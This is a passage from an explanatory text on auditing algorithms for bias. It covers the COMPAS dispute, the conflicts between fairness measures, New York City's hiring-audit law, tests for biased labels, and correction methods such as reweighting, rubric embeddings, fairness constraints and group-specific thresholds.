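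Checking every combination, however, means comparing smaller groups, whose rates vary more by chance. Two sexes and seven ethnic categories make 14 groups, so 1,000 applicants would average about 71 per group. Even if every applicant had the same 40% chance of being recommended, the highest group's recommendation rate would typically be near 50% and the lowest near 30%, a ratio of about 0.6. An auditor who compares every group with the one that has the highest rate will therefore find apparent violations in a fair system unless the groups are large.

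### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known argument over these measures began in 2016, when ProPublica journalists tested COMPAS, a score used in American courts to predict reoffending. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how they did this without access to the software. They obtained the scores of 18,610 people from the sheriff of Broward County, Florida, through a public records request. They matched the scores given before trial to court records by name and date of birth, and found errors in 3.75% of a sample of 400 matches.

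COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10. ProPublica treated a score of 5 or more as a prediction that the person would reoffend, and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. Its main comparison covered 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested, scored 5 or more | 1,369 | 505 |
| Rearrested, scored 4 or less | 532 | 461 |
| Not rearrested, scored 5 or more | 805 | 349 |
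| Not rearrested, scored 4 or less | 990 | 1,139 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| True positive rate | 72% | 52% |
| PPV | 63% | 59% |

Among people who were not rearrested, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have scored 5 or more. Among those who were rearrested, white defendants were more likely than Black defendants to have had a low score. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants.

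Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that the tool satisfied predictive parity. The last row of the table shows that defendants who scored 5 or more were rearrested at about the same rate in both groups, though the rate was slightly higher for Black defendants. Other critics argued that the right test was calibration. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) confirmed that COMPAS was approximately calibrated by race and had unequal error rates.

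Some critics thought ProPublica had set the threshold for "high risk" too low, but Chouldechova found that a significant imbalance remained when only scores above 7 counted as high risk. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) later showed that a mistake in building the dataset had inflated the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the mistake changes the PPVs but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

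### Why the measures conflict

The dispute could not end with one side correcting its arithmetic, because the two findings follow from each other when base rates differ. Let *p* be the base rate in a group of *N* people:

- *pN* people have the outcome, and the model flags *pN* × TPR of them.
- A share PPV of all flagged people have the outcome, so for each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones.
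- The wrong flags fall on the (1 − *p*)*N* people without the outcome.

Dividing the wrong flags by the number of people without the outcome gives Chouldechova's formula:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

Suppose a risk score has a PPV of 0.7 and a true positive rate of 0.6 in two groups of 1,000 people, with base rates of 50% and 30%. In the first group, it correctly flags 300 of 500 future offenders and wrongly flags 129 of the other 500 people, a false positive rate of about 26%. In the second group, it correctly flags 180 of 300 future offenders and wrongly flags 77 of the other 700 people, a rate of 11%. To lower the first group's false positive rate to 11% with the same PPV, the score could correctly flag only 26% of that group's future offenders instead of 60%.

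In ProPublica's data, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If the white group had kept its own PPV and true positive rate but had the Black group's base rate, its false positive rate would have been 38% instead of 23%. The difference in base rates therefore accounts for most, but not all, of the gap in this comparison.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result that needs no threshold. They asked whether a score could be calibrated within each group and also give the same average score to people with the outcome in both groups, and the same average to people without it. Call these two averages *y* and *x*. In a calibrated group the scores add up to the number of people who have the outcome, so

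*py* + (1 − *p*)*x* = *p*, and therefore *x* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *y*).

Two groups with different base rates can share the same *x* and *y* only if *y* = 1 and *x* = 0, which means the score predicts every case perfectly. The warehouse software is calibrated but imperfect, and its average score for good workers is 58% in group A and 50% in group B.

### What an unequal error rate shows

These proofs mean that unequal false positive rates alone don't show that a model is biased. When base rates differ between two groups, any imperfect score that means the same thing in both will produce some imbalance in error rates, even if its developers made no mistake.

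They also do not show that COMPAS was fair, because the base rates in the formula are re-arrest rates, and re-arrest is a flawed measure of reoffending.

The proofs also do not make every gap inevitable. If better inputs raised the PPV in the earlier example from 0.7 to 0.9 while the true positive rate stayed the same, the false positive rates would fall from 26% and 11% to about 7% and 3%. The conflict would remain, but false positives would harm far fewer people.

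How much an imbalance matters depends on what happens to the people flagged. Chouldechova considers a simple policy in which a high-risk rating leads to the longest permitted sentence and a low-risk rating to the shortest. Under this policy, two groups' average punishments differ by the gap between the two sentences multiplied by the difference in the groups' chances of being rated high risk. With ProPublica's false positive rates and sentences 12 months apart, Black defendants who would not be rearrested would serve about 2.6 months more on average than white defendants who also would not be rearrested. If a high score instead brought help with finding work, the same imbalance would favour Black defendants.

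Choosing between measures partly means deciding which mistakes matter most, as with the lender that refused good borrowers. *Landscape Summary*, a review by Rovatsos, Mittelstadt and Koene commissioned for a British government advisory body, concludes that we cannot expect machines to reconcile ideas of fairness that society has not reconciled.

### When nobody recorded race

Many organisations do not record race, and some applicants decline to state it. Auditors can then estimate it from surnames and addresses, as the studies of American tax audits and mortgages described earlier did. Census figures show how people with a given surname divide between groups, and where each group lives. If surname and address are unrelated within each group, then

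P(group | surname, area) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(area | group).

Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname are Black and 40% are white, and an applicant with that name lives in an area that is home to 2 in every 10,000 Black Americans and 6 in every 10,000 white Americans. Multiplying the two figures for each group gives 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 for Black and 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 for white, so the estimated probability that the applicant is Black is 1.2 / (1.2 + 2.4), or one in three.

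The estimate will be wrong for many people, including those who took a spouse's surname or who live where few others of their group do. Random mistakes make a gap look smaller. If a fifth of the people the method places in each of the warehouse's groups belong to the other, the measured rates become 44.4% and 33.6%, and the ratio rises from 0.625 to 0.76.

Other mistakes exaggerate the gap. Suppose the method misses the fifth of group B who live in group A's neighbourhoods, and the software recommends these people as often as it recommends group A. If group B's overall rate is 30%, the rate for the rest of the group is 25.5%, and an auditor who sees only the rest would calculate a ratio of 0.53. The direction of the error depends on who is misplaced, so auditors should check the method against a sample of people who have stated their race.

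Another approach is to calculate how much the missing information could matter. If *x* applicants have no recorded group, Gerchick and colleagues suppose that all of them belong to the group in question, and that the system selected either none or all of them:

selected / (applicants + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + *x*) / (applicants + *x*).

With 200 unknown applicants, group B's selection rate at the warehouse could be anywhere from 25% to 42%, and its impact ratio from 0.52 to 0.87. The ends of these ranges are extreme cases, but they show that the company could not honestly report a single ratio.

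Auditors often lack other data besides race. Rovatsos and colleagues describe limited access to data and systems as an obstacle to detecting bias. Outsiders can still run paired tests if they can submit applications, or they can match published decisions to other records, as ProPublica did. To measure false positive rates and calibration, they also need data on outcomes, which usually requires a records request or the organisation's cooperation.

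### New York's hiring audits

New York City has tried to make employers publish some of this evidence. *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), explains that Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated hiring or promotion tool unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year and the employer has published information about the audit and notified candidates. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023.

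The law requires selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. It does not set a minimum ratio. If a tool gives scores instead of picking people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. Employers may use the scores very differently. For example, if an employer interviews only the top tenth, that might include 15% of one group and 5% of the other, even though half of each group scored above the median and the audit reported a ratio of 1.

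Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a study that found few audits. Students spent up to half an hour on each employer's website. Of 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice to candidates. Some of the rest may have broken the law, but outsiders cannot tell, because the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. Wright and colleagues (2024) named their paper, *Null Compliance*, after this situation. They prefer the term "disparate impact audit" to the law's "bias audit", because the law covers only one kind of bias and only race and gender.

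Gerchick and colleagues collected the 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. In 53% of them, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8, and none of these low ratios came from comparing women with men overall. An earlier study by Wright and colleagues found that 96% of 386 individual ratios were above 0.8. Part of the difference arises because an audit with a dozen ratios is counted in the 53% even if only one of them is low. Some low ratios may also be due to chance, as the example with 14 groups suggests.

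The quality of the data is a bigger worry. Of the 116 audits, 83% lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and in several, the applicants with missing data outnumbered those included. When Gerchick and colleagues applied their bounds, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. If the applicants with missing data resembled the others in race and sex, the share fell to 28%. The law also lets auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, so figures for Native Americans and Pacific Islanders were often absent.

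Employers may pool data with other users of the same tool, or use test data if they have too few records of their own. A published audit may therefore include few or none of the employer's own decisions. One audit used randomly generated scores, which would produce roughly equal rates across groups however the tool treated real applicants.

The New York State Comptroller published the latest official review of compliance in December 2025. It covered the law's first two years, and the Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies. The staff also made test calls to the city's complaints line, and 75% of them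 never reached DCWP.

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and lacked the resources to go beyond complaints. Timko and Schmidt, who write for DCI Consulting, a seller of these audits, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that DCWP accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It refused to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. Rejected applicants can rarely tell that software was involved, so a shortage of complaints is weak evidence that employers comply.

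The department has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, more money and staff, and a research and analytics division. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (November 2026) listed algorithmic decisions among Levine's early priorities and advised companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. Fines under Local Law 144 can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

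## Testing whether the labels can be trusted

An audit based on true positive rates or calibration relies on the recorded outcomes being correct, so a model can pass it and still treat one group worse if those outcomes are wrong.

Suppose a training programme has 100 qualified applicants in each of two groups. Its assessors labelled everyone in group A correctly, but they distrusted foreign diplomas and labelled 20 of the qualified applicants in group B as unqualified. The programme's model learned from years of such labels.

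| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 100 | 100 |
| Labelled as qualified | 100 | 80 |
| Accepted, among those labelled as qualified | 80 | 64 |
| Accepted, among those wrongly labelled as unqualified | – | 4 |
| True positive rate in the audit | 80% | 80% |
| Actual true positive rate | 80% | 68% |

The audit leaves the 20 mislabelled people out of its true positive rate and counts the 16 whom the model rejected as correct rejections. If the assessors had mislabelled 20 people at random, the model could not have distinguished them from the rest. It would have accepted about 16 of them, and the actual rate would also have been 80%. The audit goes wrong because the model can use a foreign diploma to predict whom the assessors marked down.

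Selection rates do not depend on labels. *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (2022) shows that decision thresholds chosen to equalise selection rates still do so when a group's labels contain errors, whereas thresholds chosen to equalise true positive rates generally fail. In *The Fragility of Fairness*, Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) compared common measures on 14 datasets from fairness research and found that equality of selection rates was the most robust to flawed data and predictive parity the most fragile. But an auditor cannot tell from selection rates whether the rejected people were qualified, and has to test the labels themselves to find out.

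### Comparing people with the same score on another outcome

The most direct test uses an outcome that the model was not trained on but that reflects what the label is meant to measure. The auditor checks whether people with the same score do equally well on this outcome, whatever their group. The hospital study, for example, compared the illnesses of Black and white patients with the same predicted cost.

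Fawkes and colleagues give the example of a company that both trains and tests a hiring model on performance reviews, which may underrate one group. A warehouse company could check the reviews against how many orders people pack. If employees with a review score of 70 pack 40 orders an hour in group A and 46 in group B, the reviews probably underrate group B.

With many score levels, auditors often fit a regression:

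log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β₀ + β₁ × score + β₂ × group.

Here *p* is the probability of the outcome, such as meeting a packing target. If β₂ is close to zero, people with the same score meet the target about equally often in both groups. Researchers have used this regression, with re-arrest as the outcome, to test whether COMPAS is calibrated by race.

The second outcome must not share the bias of the first. Managers who underrate group B might also give its members the slowest packing stations. Fawkes and colleagues describe a similar problem in lending, where a bank that charges one group more interest makes that group's loans harder to repay. The bank's default records would be accurate, but they would not show how often the group would have repaid on equal terms.

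### Predicting what the model should not predict

Coston proposes a test of *discriminant validity*, the requirement that a model predict what it is meant to predict better than something it should not be predicting, such as race. It does not require data on the construct itself:

1. Choose one or more acceptable outcomes and one impermissible one.
2. Using separate data, convert the model's score into a calibrated probability for each outcome.
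3. Calculate how wrong each probability was for each person. One common measure is the log loss, −ln(*q*), where *q* is the probability given to what actually happened.
4. Rank the outcomes for each person from best to worst predicted, and average the rank of the impermissible one. Shuffling the outcomes at random shows how high this average could get by chance.

The model passes if the impermissible outcome ranks significantly worse than expected by chance. With three acceptable outcomes, the impermissible outcome would rank 2.5 on average by chance.

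Coston applied the test to a model that predicted first-year law school grades from admission test scores and college grades. The acceptable outcomes were first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed for gender, which was the worst-predicted outcome for 45.7% of students and the best-predicted for 2.4%. It did not pass for race, which was the best-predicted outcome for 91% of students.

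The 91% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because 93% of the students were white. Giving every student a 93% chance of being white would produce a log loss of only 0.07 for each white student. Giving every student a 50% chance of having grades above the median would produce a log loss of 0.69. Race would therefore have a lower log loss than both grade measures for 93% of students, even if the score revealed nothing about race. Coston calibrates the score separately for each outcome to prevent such distortions, but calibration doesn't remove this one.

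A measure that does not depend on the groups' sizes gives stronger evidence that the model's score revealed race better than it predicted the grades the model was trained on. The score ranked a random white student above a random non-white student 89% of the time, but it ranked a student with above-median first-year grades above one with lower grades only 63% of the time.

Coston also tested COMPAS, with re-arrest as the acceptable outcome. The score did not pass the test for age (being under 25) or race (being Black), though race narrowly missed the required significance level (0.0255 against 0.025). A model that does not pass may be invalid, or there may be too little data to tell. Even a pass would not have shown that re-arrest is a good measure of crime.

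### Measures that need only the dataset

The separation difference, which Ceccon and colleagues propose as a sign of label bias, needs only the labels, the inputs and each person's group. An analyst trains a model on part of the data and checks how well it ranks the rest. Let A⁺ be a random person in the advantaged group with a positive label and A⁻ one with a negative label, and likewise for the disadvantaged group B. The separation difference is

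½ × {[P(A⁺ above B⁻) − P(B⁺ above A⁻)] + [P(A⁺ above A⁻) − P(B⁺ above B⁻)]}.

Suppose the model ranks a successful person from group A above an unsuccessful person from group B 90% of the time, but ranks a successful person from B above an unsuccessful person from A only 70% of the time. When both people are from the same group, it ranks the successful one higher 84% of the time in A and 78% of the time in B. The separation difference is half the sum of these two gaps, or ½ × (0.20 + 0.06) = 0.13. Mislabelling tends to raise it because some people in group B who resemble successes are wrongly labelled as failures, which makes it harder for the model to separate successes from failures in that group.

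When the researchers relabelled more and more of the disadvantaged group's successes, as in the experiments described earlier, the separation difference rose in nearly every dataset. It stayed fairly stable when they removed people or added a proxy. On the COMPAS data, however, the false labels hardly changed it.

Ceccon and colleagues give no threshold for a worrying value, so the measure is mainly useful for comparing datasets. It can also rise for other reasons. Thin credit files make rankings less accurate for one group even if every default is recorded correctly, and a real difference in success rates can widen the gap between the two cross-group comparisons.

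Their measure for proxies, described earlier, is how well the other inputs predict each person's group. It indicates how easily a model can pass on a bias in the labels. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, express this link in a formula. They took 1,112 applications to a master's programme, which admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20, and raised men's scores by an average of *b* points while lowering women's by the same amount. They then trained models on the altered scores and compared male and female versions of each application. The expected gap is

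gap with the original scores + 2*b* × *R*,

where *R* is how much switching the version changes the estimated probability that the applicant is male. The researchers had left gender out of the inputs, but *R* was still 0.91, because the text of the applications revealed it. A bias of one point in each direction would therefore move the gap by 1.82 points in men's favour. If *R* were zero, the bias would not affect the gap at all. The formula assumes that the label bias depends only on a person's group.

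### Outcomes for people nobody observed

None of these tests can fill in the outcomes missing from selective labels, such as how a detained defendant would have behaved if released. But if a court assigns cases to judges at random, differences between the judges can show how a whole group of defendants would have behaved if released.

Suppose a rota gives every judge a similar mix of defendants. One judge releases 80% of the defendants from group B, and 30% of those released miss a court date or get arrested again. A more lenient judge releases 90%, and 35% of those released do so. If the rate keeps rising in a straight line, it would reach 40% for a judge who releases everyone, or about 400 of every 1,000 defendants from group B.

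The stricter judge released 800 of the 1,000, and 240 of them broke the rules. She therefore released 93% of the people who would have behaved well (560 of 600) and 60% of those who would not (240 of 400). By doing the same calculation for group A, an auditor can compare release rates among people who would have behaved alike, without knowing what any particular detained person would have done.

*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) applied this method to 595,186 cases heard by 268 judges in New York City. Within the same court and period, judges released white defendants 6.8 percentage points more often than Black defendants. Among defendants with equal potential for misconduct, the gap was 4.2 points by the most cautious of the paper's main estimates. The difference in misconduct risk explains about a third of the original gap.

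The researchers made the same kind of comparison for an algorithm in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021). They trained it on data from released defendants, without race as an input, and set it to release as many people as the judges had. Its recommended release rate was 7.9 percentage points higher for white defendants than for Black defendants with the same misconduct potential, a larger gap than the judges'. An auditor who used only the records of released defendants would have found a gap 1.2 percentage points smaller, so the missing outcomes for detained defendants made little difference here.

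Such gaps arise partly because the inputs differ between people who would behave the same way. *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024) found that Black defendants were more likely to have a previous felony conviction than white defendants with the same misconduct potential. A conventional algorithm gave them risk scores 2.5 points (8%) higher.

These gaps can appear even when the developer made no mistake. As the COMPAS dispute showed, any calibrated but imperfect score treats people with the same outcome differently when base rates differ. Here the base rates are the estimated misconduct rates, which were 35% for white defendants and 44% for Black defendants. Those estimates depend on extending a line beyond the judges in the data. Arnold and colleagues calculated that the true rates would have to be 17 points apart, rather than nine, for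 the judges' gap to disappear.

The definition of misconduct included re-arrest, so biased policing could have affected the labels. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis of judges using only missed court dates, which depend less on the police, and got similar results. If the police are more likely to re-arrest Black defendants for the same behaviour, the main estimate understates the judges' gap.

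The method could work elsewhere if a rota assigns cases to officials, such as benefits examiners, who differ in strictness. It cannot recover outcomes for people who never enter the system. Fawkes and colleagues mention firms that women know not to apply to. An audit of such a firm's applicants would miss the women who did not apply.

### How much label bias would overturn a result

When an auditor cannot measure label bias, *sensitivity analysis* shows how much of it would change the conclusion. If assessors mislabelled *h* more qualified people in group B of the training programme, beyond the 80 they recognised, and the model accepts a fifth of them, the group's actual true positive rate is

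(64 + 0.2*h*) / (80 + *h*).

With seven or eight such people, the rate falls to 75%, five points below group A's. If the model accepts half of the mislabelled people, the same gap requires 16 of them. The programme could then ask whether its assessors plausibly made that many mistakes.

Fawkes and colleagues generalise this into a procedure for most of the common fairness measures. The auditor first draws a *causal graph*, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. In the training programme, one arrow runs from an applicant's real qualifications to the label. If assessors treat equally qualified people differently because of their group, another arrow runs from the applicant's group to the label. The auditor then limits how strongly the group can affect the label and adds any other known facts, such as that assessors never pass an unqualified person. A computer finds the highest and lowest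 values of the fairness measure that fit both the records and these assumptions.

In many cases the resulting range was so wide that the original audit was almost uninformative. All 14 datasets had at least one of three problems: a doubtful proxy for what was meant to be measured, missing outcomes, or an outcome affected by another of the decision-maker's policies, such as the bank's interest rates. About 60% had all three.

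In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020), Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova used sensitivity analysis to revisit COMPAS. They considered the case where Black and white defendants reoffended equally often, but the police missed more of the white reoffenders. In ProPublica's data, this would require about 295 undetected reoffenders among the 1,488 white defendants who were not rearrested.

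| | White, as recorded | White, if all 295 had low scores | White, if all 295 had high scores | Black, as recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 23% | 29% | 5% | 45% |
| True positive rate | 52% | 40% | 63% | 72% |
| PPV | 59% | 59% | 94% | 63% |

The gaps in both error rates would remain wherever the 295 fell on the scale, and in most cases at least one gap would grow. ProPublica's charge against the tool would therefore still have applied even if reoffending rates had been equal.

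The finding that COMPAS was calibrated is more fragile. If 20 white reoffenders, all with a score of 8, had gone undetected, COMPAS would fail one of the tests. That is an extreme case, but 30 would be enough even if no more than about a tenth of the reoffenders at any score had gone undetected.

Label bias can also make a well-calibrated score look biased. Fogliato and colleagues built a risk score from Pennsylvania sentencing data that overestimated white offenders' risk of re-arrest relative to Black offenders'. If the police had missed just 6.9% of white reoffenders and no Black reoffenders, the score could have been calibrated for actual reoffending. In that case, a developer who adjusted it to match the arrest records could have put Black offenders at a disadvantage.

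### When two explanations fit the same records

Without an outside measure or an assumption about how the labels arose, no calculation can distinguish a real difference between groups from a difference in recording. The training programme's records show 100 qualified people in group A and 80 in group B. The records, any model trained on them and any statistic calculated from them would be the same if group B had only 80 qualified people and the assessors had made no mistakes. Ceccon and colleagues acknowledge that their own measures have this limit.

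A biased result on a paired test does not prove that the labels are biased either. Isley and colleagues found that their model slightly favoured the female versions of applications even when they trained it on the officers' original scores. Predictions based on more information, including past student performance, showed almost no such bias. The first model probably lacked information relevant to admission and used signs of gender instead. The researchers suggest that Amazon's recruiting tool might have penalised the word "women's" for a similar reason, rather than because recruiters had been prejudiced.

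The outside evidence need not cover everyone. The training programme could ask new assessors, who do not know the original labels, to examine a random sample of rejected applicants from both groups. If they found far more qualified people among group B's rejections than among group A's, the original labels would be hard to defend, provided that the new assessors did not also distrust foreign diplomas.

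### An order for the checks

It makes sense to start with the checks that rely least on statistics:

1. Find out who assigned the labels, by what rule, and which people have none. This costs little, and it could have shown the lender in the first example that its branches defined default differently.
2. Recheck a random sample of labels, including negative ones, or find a second outcome and compare people with equal scores.
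3. Measure how well the inputs reveal group membership.
4. If many outcomes are missing, look for cases that chance assigned to stricter and more lenient officials.
5. Calculate how much label bias would overturn the result, and publish that figure with the audit.

Later users of a dataset cannot repeat most of this work unless its creators document how they made it. Ceccon and colleagues propose attaching a *Data Bias Profile* to each dataset with three numbers: the difference between the groups' shares of the data, the separation difference, and how well the inputs predict the protected attribute. Their example profiles showed strong proxies and considerable label bias for marital status in the Adult income data, but little of either for race in the Folktables employment data. Removing the strongest proxy greatly reduced the gaps between groups in Adult but hardly changed them in Folktables,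 as expected from the profiles.

The researchers call the profile a first version that needs further work. It should accompany a written description of how the labels came about, because readers cannot identify a cause from the numbers alone.

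## Correcting the data, the model or the decision

An organisation that finds a bias can change the data (preprocessing), how it trains the model (inprocessing), or how it turns scores into decisions (postprocessing). The right choice depends on what is wrong. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) uses these three terms, which are standard in the field.

| Flaw | Remedy most likely to help | What it changes |
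|---|---|---|
| The target is a convenient stand-in | Choose a target closer to the construct, such as illness instead of cost | Data |
| Past judgements were prejudiced | Recheck the labels, reweight the records, or restrict the inputs to relevant facts | Data |
| Records exist only where someone looked | Check some cases at random, or weight each record by how unlikely it was to be found | Data |
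| A group is scarce | Collect more records from it, if small numbers cause the errors | Data |
| An input is less accurate for one group | Measure it better or add another input | Data |
| A proxy carries a bias in the labels | Drop the input, or find an equally useful model that relies on it less | Data or model |
| The labels are sound but error rates differ | Train under a constraint, or set a threshold for each group | Model or decision |

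Constraints and thresholds need no new data, which makes them attractive, but they usually take the recorded labels as correct.

### Reweighting the records

An organisation that can't recheck its labels can change how much each record counts in training. Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders proposed the best-known formula in 2011:

weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group, label).

The numerator is the share of records that would have this group and this label if the two were unrelated. The denominator is the actual share. For example, the college invited 160 of 300 applicants from group A and 100 of 300 from group B, or 260 of 600 overall. If group made no difference, each group would have received 130 invitations.

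| | Actual number | Number if unrelated | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, invited | 160 | 130 | 0.81 |
| Group A, not invited | 140 | 170 | 1.21 |
| Group B, invited | 100 | 130 | 1.30 |
| Group B, not invited | 200 | 170 | 0.85 |

With these weights, both groups have the same invitation rate in the training data, but the model's decisions may not change. Before reweighting, the college's model gave applicants with middle grades a score of 60% in group A and 30% in group B. Afterwards the scores are about 50% and 40%. Group A still ranks higher, so if the college fills 260 interviews from the top of the list, it again invites 160 people from group A and 100 from group B.

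The formula fails here because it ignores grades. Weights calculated separately at each grade level would give both groups a rate of 45% at middle grades and remove the preference. But this assumes that applicants with equal grades deserve equal rates, just as the simpler formula assumes that the two groups deserve equal rates overall. Ceccon and colleagues point out that methods for correcting label bias generally depend on simplifying assumptions. If a difference between the groups is real, reweighting the data to remove it introduces an error.

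### Replacing an application's text with a rubric

Another approach keeps the biased labels but makes it harder for the model to learn the bias. Isley and colleagues developed it in the admissions experiment described earlier, where they raised men's scores by *b* points and lowered women's by the same amount. Their formula implies that a model passes on such a bias only to the extent that its inputs reveal gender. With the original scores, their first model favoured women by 0.64 points, so a bias of one point in each direction would produce a net gap of about 1.2 points in men's favour.

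Gender was easy to predict from that model's inputs because most of them were *embeddings*, lists of numbers that software produces from text. No single number has an obvious meaning, but the applicant's gender could be predicted almost perfectly from the roughly 1,000 numbers for each application taken together (0.996 on a scale where 0.5 is chance). When the researchers raised *b* to 2.5, hardly any women remained in the top fifth of applicants, and the top fifth's average original score also fell.

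Existing remedies had drawbacks. Removing names, pronouns and other signs of gender from the text only reduced the figure to 0.813, because subtler patterns remained. Removing everything correlated with gender from the embeddings pushed each sex's share of places towards its share of applicants, which penalises whichever sex is better qualified. Averaging the predictions for the male and female versions of each application guarantees a perfect result on a paired test. But the original model's slight preference for women seems to have made up for relevant information missing from the embeddings, so averaging put women at an unfair disadvantage.

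The researchers instead worked with admissions staff to list 396 things that matter in an application, such as coursework, grades, work experience and the content of references. Language models from OpenAI's GPT-5 series scored every application on each item, and the researchers trained a simple model to predict the admissions score from these *rubric embeddings*. The item scores gave little indication of gender (0.617). At every level of bias, the paired test showed almost no gap, and the top fifth of applicants included more women and had higher original scores than under any other method tested.

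An ordinary accuracy test would have led to the wrong choice of model, because it would have compared predictions with the biased scores. The models that used the text embeddings predicted those scores better, but the rubric model predicted the original scores better.

The comparison somewhat favoured the rubric, because the researchers treated the officers' original scores as the truth and built the rubric from what the same officers look for. The added bias also depended only on gender. In another simulation, they gave extra points to applicants with degrees in economics, business or engineering, most of whom were men. The rubric model still passed the paired test, but its choices got worse as the bonus grew, because the rubric recorded degree subject. A rubric takes time and expertise to write, and so far the evidence comes from one master's programme.

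### Training under a constraint

A developer can also have the computer find the most accurate model that satisfies a fairness condition. *Equal opportunity* requires the same true positive rate in each group. *Equalised odds* requires the same false positive rate as well, and *demographic parity* requires the same selection rate. These conditions can conflict. In a lending example in Google Research's *Attacking discrimination with smarter machine learning*, equal lending rates leave creditworthy people in one group with a smaller chance of a loan than those in the other.

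A fairness constraint normally lowers accuracy somewhat, because it rules out models the computer might otherwise choose. But that accuracy is measured against the recorded labels. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, proved that when those labels are biased in certain ways, an equal-opportunity constraint leads to the model that is most accurate on the true labels.

Suppose 600 people from group A and 200 from group B apply for a training course. In each group, half the applicants look strong on paper. Of these, 80% are suitable, compared with 20% of the others. Assessors label group A correctly, but they mark a random half of the suitable people in group B as unsuitable.

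| | Labelled suitable | Labelled unsuitable |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, strong | 240 | 60 |
| Group A, others | 60 | 240 |
| Group B, strong | 40 | 60 |
| Group B, others | 10 | 90 |

The best rule is to accept strong applicants from both groups. Without a constraint, the model would reject everyone in group B, because even most of its strong applicants have a negative label. Equal opportunity would allow this only if the model also rejected everyone in group A, which would contradict 350 labels. Accepting the strong applicants contradicts only 190 labels and satisfies the constraint, because the recorded true positive rate is 80% in both groups (240 of 300 and 40 of 50). Training with the constraint therefore produces the right rule even though no one has identified the false labels.

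This works because random mislabelling reduces the number of positive labels among strong and weak applicants in the same proportion. The theorem also assumes that the groups have equal base rates, and that the best rule selects the same share of each group and is wrong equally often in both, with its errors spread evenly. Let *r* be group B's share of the population and η the best rule's error rate. In group B, suitable people's records survive with probability β₊ and unsuitable people's with probability β₋, and assessors mislabel a share ν of the suitable people who remain. Two inequalities must then hold:

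(1 − *r*)(1 − 2η) + *r*[(1 − η)β₊(1 − 2ν) − ηβ₋] > 0

(1 − *r*)(1 − 2η) + *r*[(1 − η)β₋ − ηβ₊(1 − 2ν)] > 0.

In the example, *r* is 0.25, η is 0.2, ν is 0.5 and no records are missing, so the two sums are 0.40 and 0.65. If group B makes up at most a quarter of the population and η is below one third, both inequalities hold however severe the bias is. But if the groups were equally large and the best rule were wrong 40% of the time, the first sum would be −0.1, and a model trained under the constraint would reject everyone in both groups.

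In *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, Sharma and Deshpande (2023) proved that the constraint works in Blum and Stangl's setting only if both inequalities hold. They also extended the result to cases where the best rule is wrong more often about some people than others, provided the base rates stay equal.

Real assessors rarely make mistakes at random. In the earlier example, where assessors distrusted foreign diplomas, the model already satisfied equal opportunity when measured against their labels, so the constraint would have changed nothing.

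Other remedies fail under different conditions. Equalised odds would forbid the right rule for the training course, because accepting the strong applicants produces a recorded false positive rate of 20% in group A and 40% in group B. Equalised odds works if records of suitable people are missing but the labels on the remaining records are correct. Demographic parity fails in that situation, because the best rule then selects a smaller share of group B's remaining records.

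Reweighting group B's positive labels to match group A's rate works when records of suitable people are missing or when people are mislabelled, but it can fail when a group's data has two faults at once. Suppose 100 of 400 people in group B are suitable. Two thirds of the 300 unsuitable people are missing from the records, and assessors have mislabelled half the suitable ones. Of the 200 people left, 50 have a positive label, which matches the correct rate of one in four. If group A's rate is also one in four, reweighting changes nothing, and half the suitable people still have the wrong label. An organisation therefore needs some idea of how the bias arose before it can choose a correction.

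### A threshold for each group

If a model already exists, the simplest correction is to keep its scores and set a different threshold for each group. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) explains how to find the best thresholds. To satisfy equal opportunity, the analyst tries different true positive rates, finds the threshold that produces each rate in each group, and keeps the pair of thresholds with the lowest expected loss. Equalised odds is harder to satisfy. It may require deciding some cases at random, and it limits accuracy in every group to what the score achieves for the group it predicts worst.

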